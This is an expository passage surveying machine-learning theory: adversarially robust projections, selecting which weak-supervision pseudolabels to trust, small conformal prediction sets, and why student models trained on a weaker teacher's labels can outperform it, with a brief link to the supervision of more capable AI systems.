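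Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, designed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding subspaces whose projections are less sensitive to changes in the data. If a subspace with a certain error and sensitivity exists, the algorithm finds one whose error and sensitivity are at most a constant factor larger. A version of it works even if an adversary has altered every training point. For example, suppose the points have length 1 and 10,000 coordinates, and a good subspace exists on which changes of up to 1 in every coordinate move the projection by at most 2.5. Changes of 0.1 per coordinate can move such a point by ten times its length, but ignoring constants, the algorithm can tolerate changes of nearly 0.4 per coordinate, compared with 0.01 for ordinary PCA.

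In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. They built on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most frequent label. If one label is clearly the most frequent, it is almost certain to remain so for every image within a certain distance. More noise can increase this distance, but too much hides the image. Natural images lose little when projected onto a suitable subspace, so Awasthi and colleagues reduced each colour channel from 1,024 dimensions to 200 and added noise only within those. The noise can then be about 2.3 times as strong in each direction without being stronger overall.

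They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They required at least 35% of test images to have a correct label that provably withstands any change of length up to 1. Under this requirement, their network classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. The earlier method did better when the changes were very small, because the projection loses some detail. The certificate works for any network, but it applies to one image at a time. Unlike the results for linear and quadratic classifiers, it does not guarantee that training will find a robust network.

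### Choosing which labels to trust

Expert labels are expensive, so people often train models on cheap labels that may be wrong or missing. This is called weak supervision. To sort reviews into positive and negative, they might write one rule that labels any review containing "good" as positive and another that labels any review containing "bad" as negative. A label model, which can be as simple as a majority vote, resolves conflicts between the rules and gives a pseudolabel to each review that at least one rule covers. A classifier then trains on the pseudolabels as if they were true.

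The standard systems used every pseudolabel. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) found that this was nearly always a mistake. A classifier generally benefits from more examples, but a rule that labels text containing "good" as positive also labels "not good" as positive, and the classifier learns from those errors too. Removing unreliable pseudolabels leaves fewer but more accurately labeled examples. However, unreliable pseudolabels are difficult to identify without knowing the true labels.

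They used the cut statistic, which Muhlenbach and colleagues had introduced to find mislabelled examples. A pretrained language model turns each review into a list of numbers, so that similar reviews are close together. The method links each review to its 20 nearest neighbours and adds up the links to reviews with a different pseudolabel, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then compares this total with the total expected from random labels.

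Suppose half the pseudolabels are positive and a review has 20 equally close neighbours. If the labels were random, 10 neighbours would disagree with the review on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If only 2 disagree, that count is 3.6 standard deviations below the average, and the review's pseudolabel is probably right. If 12 disagree, the pseudolabel is suspect. The method ranks all the reviews this way and keeps a chosen fraction with the least disagreement.

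Lang and colleagues tested the method on WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, with five label models and classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy rose for most combinations, by up to 19 percentage points. Each classifier used the same representation as the cut statistic and might have corrected the bad labels without help, so the gains were not guaranteed. The results date from 2022, and both language models are very small by current standards.

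The method still needs some true labels to decide how many pseudolabels to keep. Lang and colleagues tried fractions from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%, and chose the one that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. The cut statistic cannot detect errors that a whole neighbourhood shares. If the rules label every sarcastic review as positive and the language model places those reviews close together, their pseudolabels all agree and look reliable. The 2024 theory of how a student can outperform its teacher also depends on how correct and incorrect pseudolabels are distributed among neighbours.

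### Small prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vijayaraghavan covers in his course on unreliable models, produces ranges or sets of answers and guarantees how often they contain the true one. The set of all possible answers always satisfies this guarantee, as *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) notes, but it is useless. Researchers therefore prefer methods that produce small sets, but they have mostly measured their size in experiments and proved little about it.

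Suppose a journey takes 20 to 22 minutes on most days, but 40 to 42 minutes on the three days in ten when a bridge is closed. A single range that contains the journey time on 90% of days has to include the gap between 22 and 40 minutes, so it is about 20 minutes wide. Two separate ranges of 2 minutes each contain the journey time every day.

However, the problem is impossible if the sets can have any shape. With records of 1,000 journeys, we could draw a tiny range around each recorded time. Together these ranges would contain every recorded time and have almost no total width, but they would miss nearly every new one. A method that has to work for every possible distribution can't find the smallest valid set from a finite sample, so any guarantee about size has to restrict the comparison.

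*Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) was the second paper on the subject that year by Vijayaraghavan, Chao Gao, Liren Shan and Vaidehi Srinivas. It covers predictions of many quantities at once, where the size of a set is its volume. They compared their algorithm's set with the smallest valid set in a chosen class, such as all balls. Small errors matter much more in this setting, because in 100 dimensions a ball whose radius is 10% too large has nearly 14,000 times the volume.

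Gao and colleagues also proved that finding a set that is both in the class and close to the smallest can be computationally intractable. They therefore guarantee only that the volume of their set is within a certain factor of the volume of the best set in the class. When they applied the algorithm to conformal prediction, they kept the usual guarantee of containing the true answer.

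## How a student model can outperform its teacher

In weak supervision, a student model is trained on its teacher's pseudolabels, without any true labels. The student often becomes more accurate than the teacher, even though a student powerful enough to copy the teacher should copy its mistakes too. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) set out to explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on some of the examples that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it also does well on the kinds of examples that the teacher left unlabelled, although its training included none of them.

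### Why earlier theory missed both effects

The teacher in their running example labels film reviews by two rules. A review containing "incredible" is positive, one containing "horrible" is negative, and the rest get no label. In 2020 Fu and colleagues published a bound on the error of students trained this way. If the teacher is wrong on a share α of the covered examples (those with a pseudolabel), the student's error on them is at most 4α(1 − α). When the teacher's error is 0.1, the bound is 0.36.

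This bound is higher than the error of any teacher that is wrong less than 75% of the time, so it can't show pseudolabel correction. It also counts every uncovered example as an error, though random guessing would get half of them right. The two words determine the label of only about 6% of the reviews that Lang and colleagues used, so the bound on overall error is at least 94%.

Part of the problem is that the bound ignores what kind of model the student is, so it cannot explain why one kind does better than another. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It can reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but it then learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word. When Lang and colleagues trained one, it was right on 50.1% of test reviews, about the same as guessing, since half the reviews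 were positive. A student that used a pretrained language model's representation of the reviews was right on 81.8%.

Theories of learning from noisy labels did not fit either. They usually assume that some labels are wrong at random, but a rule makes the same mistakes every time. For example, a rule that labels every review containing "incredible" as positive will always mislabel a review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden".

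### The argument from expansion

Lang and colleagues first give each example a set of neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a review. They then consider each true label separately, looking only at the examples that have it, such as the negative reviews. The "incredible burden" review has the wrong pseudolabel, but a paraphrase containing "a horrible burden" has the right one.

The main assumption, called expansion, is that large sets of correctly labelled examples have many neighbours among the mislabelled ones. If the expansion is 0.8, for instance, the neighbours of any set containing half the correctly labelled reviews must include at least 40% of the mislabelled reviews. The assumption does not apply to small sets or to sets that could not arise from the answers of a student of the chosen type.

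The student must also be robust, which at first means giving an example and all its neighbours the same label. This is adversarial robustness, as in Vijayaraghavan's work with Awasthi, except that the neighbours are paraphrases of the example instead of copies with small changes to each coordinate.

Suppose the teacher pseudolabels 1,000 negative reviews, 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. The expansion is 0.8 and the student is fully robust. If the student is right on all 900, it is also right on their neighbours, which include at least 80 of the 100 mislabelled reviews, so it disagrees with the teacher at least 80 times. To copy one more of the teacher's mistakes, it would have to get at least 11 of the correctly labelled reviews wrong, which would increase the total disagreement. A student that agrees with the teacher as often as it can is therefore wrong on at most 20 reviews.

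Training is rarely that successful. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 100 reviews, in the worst case it corrects 78 of the teacher's mistakes, copies the other 22 and makes 22 new ones. Its error is then 4.4%, still less than half the teacher's 10%.

The theorem on pseudolabel correction states a simpler but looser version of this calculation:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + r · 2α/(1 − 2α)

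Here D is the share of covered examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, α is the teacher's error, c is the expansion and r is the share of examples at which the student is not robust. With α = 0.1, c = 0.8, D = 0.1 and r = 0, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.08. Without expansion, the best bound on the student's error is D + α, or 0.2. The theorem requires that the teacher be right more than half the time on each label and that D and r not be too large.

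A similar argument bounds the student's error on the reviews without pseudolabels. If the student gets some of these wrong, it also gets their correctly labelled neighbours wrong, and if it gets others right, it also gets their mislabelled neighbours right. In both cases it disagrees with the teacher on those neighbours. Suppose the uncovered negative reviews have an expansion of 0.8 to both kinds of covered review, and the student is wrong on a share e of them. It must then disagree with the teacher on at least 720e + 80(1 − e) of the 1,000 covered reviews. If it actually disagrees on 100, e is at most about 3%, provided that sets this small still expand.

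This second theorem generalizes a well-known 1998 result by Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell on co-training, in which two classifiers each see a different part of every example and learn from each other's labels. Their proof assumed that the two parts are independent once the true label is fixed, an assumption that rarely holds for real data.

### Students that are robust on average

Full robustness is a strict requirement, because a student fails it if a single odd paraphrase changes its label. Earlier theories based on expansion required full robustness on all or most examples, even though weak supervision works well with students that were not trained to be robust. Lang and colleagues therefore let the student label a small share of each example's neighbours differently from the example itself.

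A set of reviews may have a large neighbourhood only because of a few rare paraphrases, and the student may fail on those. The revised theorems therefore require robust expansion, which means the neighbourhood must stay large even if an adversary removes a small share of the links, with links between common examples weighted more heavily. The idea comes from research on random walks and graph partitioning, including a 2023 partitioning paper that Vijayaraghavan wrote with Makarychev, Makarychev and Shan.

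Suppose the student labels, on average, 1% of a review's neighbours differently from the review itself. Then at most 10% of reviews can have more than 10% of their neighbours labelled differently. If the robust expansion is still 0.8, the limit on the student's error in the example rises only from 4.4% to 6.3%. This holds even if every review has some paraphrase that the student labels differently.

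### The experiment with film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The teacher labeled each review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often, which gave pseudolabels to about 1,500 training reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of the pretrained language model SentenceBERT. It reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels for all 25,000 reviews.

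Two reviews in a collection are almost never paraphrases of each other, so the researchers had to generate paraphrases to use as neighbours. For each mislabelled review, one language model produced a paraphrase that contained neither word, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the correct word. The researchers used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment had stayed the same.

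The table gives the highest error in five training runs, together with the bounds that Lang and colleagues calculated from the measured expansion:

| True label | Teacher's error, covered reviews | Bound, covered reviews | Student's error, covered reviews | Bound, uncovered reviews | Student's error, uncovered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (label 0) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
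| Positive (label 1) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

On covered negative reviews, the expansion was 0.85 and the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes, as the bound predicted. On covered positive reviews, the expansion was only 0.50. The bound on the student's error was above the teacher's error, and in the worst run the student did slightly worse than the teacher. The student averaged 69.1% accuracy over the five runs, compared with the teacher's 67.1%, but the runs varied by more than this difference. On uncovered reviews, which the teacher does not label, the student did much better than guessing for both labels.

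An earlier theory by Wei and colleagues could not have produced these predictions. It applies only if the teacher covers at least two thirds of the examples. For the positive reviews, it also requires expansion of at least 0.49 in the opposite direction, from mislabelled to correctly labelled reviews, but the measured value was 0.32.

The bounds in the table are not strict guarantees, because Lang and colleagues left out the term for examples at which the student is not robust. They proved that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but they had no efficient way to find the set of reviews with the lowest expansion, so they used a heuristic, taking the lowest value among the five trained students. The true expansion may be lower, which would make the bounds higher. They acknowledge that the experiments are narrow and that the paper offers no new training method, though they suggest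 looking for students that fit the pseudolabels while treating neighbours alike. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used their bounds to justify a method that lowers the teacher's error rate.

An outside group has since measured expansion on a very different problem, outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brains. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose image model as the teacher and a specialized network as the student. The teacher's error was 0.19, the student's was 0.16, and the expansion was 0.43. The resulting bound on the student's error was 0.32, well above the teacher's error, so the theory did not predict the improvement, though Bai and colleagues regard the bound as reasonably close to the student's actual error. Some of the gain may also have come from the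 student having eight image channels while the teacher had only two.

### The connection to AI alignment

The term "weak-to-strong generalization" comes from a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Such systems did not exist, so the researchers used a small language model to stand in for the people and a larger one for the future system. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student did nearly 20% better than its teacher on language tasks. The method worked less well on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people prefer.

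Lang and colleagues describe their results as a step towards a theoretical understanding of these effects. OpenAI partly funded their project through a "Superalignment Fast" grant. It uses the term "superalignment" for the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than people.

Their experiment is much simpler than that problem, since the teacher relies on two words and the student is a linear classifier. The theorems are more general and suggest when human supervision could work. The cases people misjudge would have to be close to cases they judge correctly, and the model would have to treat the two alike. If people misjudge a whole category, as the rules in the earlier example mislabelled sarcastic reviews, those cases may have no correctly labelled neighbours, and the theorems then don't guarantee that the model will correct the errors.

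### Later theories

Expansion shows that a student can correct its teacher's mistakes, but it gives only an upper limit on the student's error. Other researchers have calculated how much the student gains. Moses Charikar, who supervised Vijayaraghavan's doctorate, showed with colleagues in 2024 that when error is measured by squared difference, the student's gain is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. Suppose two paraphrases both deserve a score of 4, and the teacher gives them 6 and 4. If the student has to give both the same score, the closest it can get to the teacher's scores is 5. The teacher's squared errors add up to 4 and the student's to 2, so the student gains 2, which equals their total squared disagreement. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the result to other measures of error in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*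 (2025).

The original result assumes that the student's class of models contains the truth, and that any average of two models in the class also belongs to it. An analysis based on expansion needs neither assumption. However, Lang and colleagues needed true labels to measure expansion, while the student's disagreement with the teacher is easy to measure without them.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's improvement over the teacher is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Since training reduces this disagreement, too much training can remove the student's advantage. They also proved limits on how well the student's confidence matches its accuracy, a question the expansion theory does not cover.

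Xue and colleagues object that the expansion argument explains correction only by underfitting, in which the student fails to fit some of the wrong labels. Large networks can fit every label in their training data and still do well on new examples, which researchers call benign overfitting. In Xue and colleagues' example, the teacher's prediction is 0.6 times the true value plus some noise. Its mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from the factor of 0.6 and 0.24 from the noise. The student's representation consists of the true value and a very large number of random coordinates. The student uses the random coordinates to memorize the teacher's noise on the training examples, but these coordinates have almost no effect on its predictions for new examples. It reproduces only the factor of 0.6, so its error on new examples is 0.16.

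Lang and colleagues' theorem can still apply to a student that memorizes its training labels but departs from the teacher on new examples, because the theorem measures disagreement over all covered examples. Xue and colleagues' theory explains why a student would behave that way, which the theorem does not. They also derived a measure computed only from the two models' representations, without true labels. It correlated strongly with the students' errors in experiments that included 52 language models.

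Expansion also does not explain why more pseudolabels can make a student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the student is no more powerful than the teacher and trains by the same rule. The student learns too little if it has too few pseudolabels, and can inherit the teacher's noise if it has too many. With an intermediate number, it can outperform the teacher, because a limited number of examples can pass on more of the useful signal than of the noise. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

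Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student learns the simpler components of the teacher's predictions first and stops training before learning much of the rest. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) compares how fast the two models' errors fall as data and model size increase. If most of the teacher's error comes from chance variation in its training, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's.

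These results give exact thresholds and rates, but only for simple models and under specific assumptions about the data. Expansion applies to any distribution of examples and any pattern of mistakes. It also covers a teacher that leaves most examples unlabelled, whereas both Xue and colleagues and Zeinalpour and Najafi assume the teacher can label every example the student trains on.

Lang and colleagues analysed how an already trained student treats neighbours, but did not explain how training produces a robust student. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed the training steps of a two-layer network. They assumed that pretraining had already narrowed down where in the network's representation the relevant feature lay. They proved that training on the weak teacher's outputs then finds the feature and preserves what the network had learned for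 other tasks. Standard fine-tuning on the true values made the network forget other tasks whose features resembled the new one. Their experiments used synthetic data, so it is unclear how closely the process resembles the training of a large language model.
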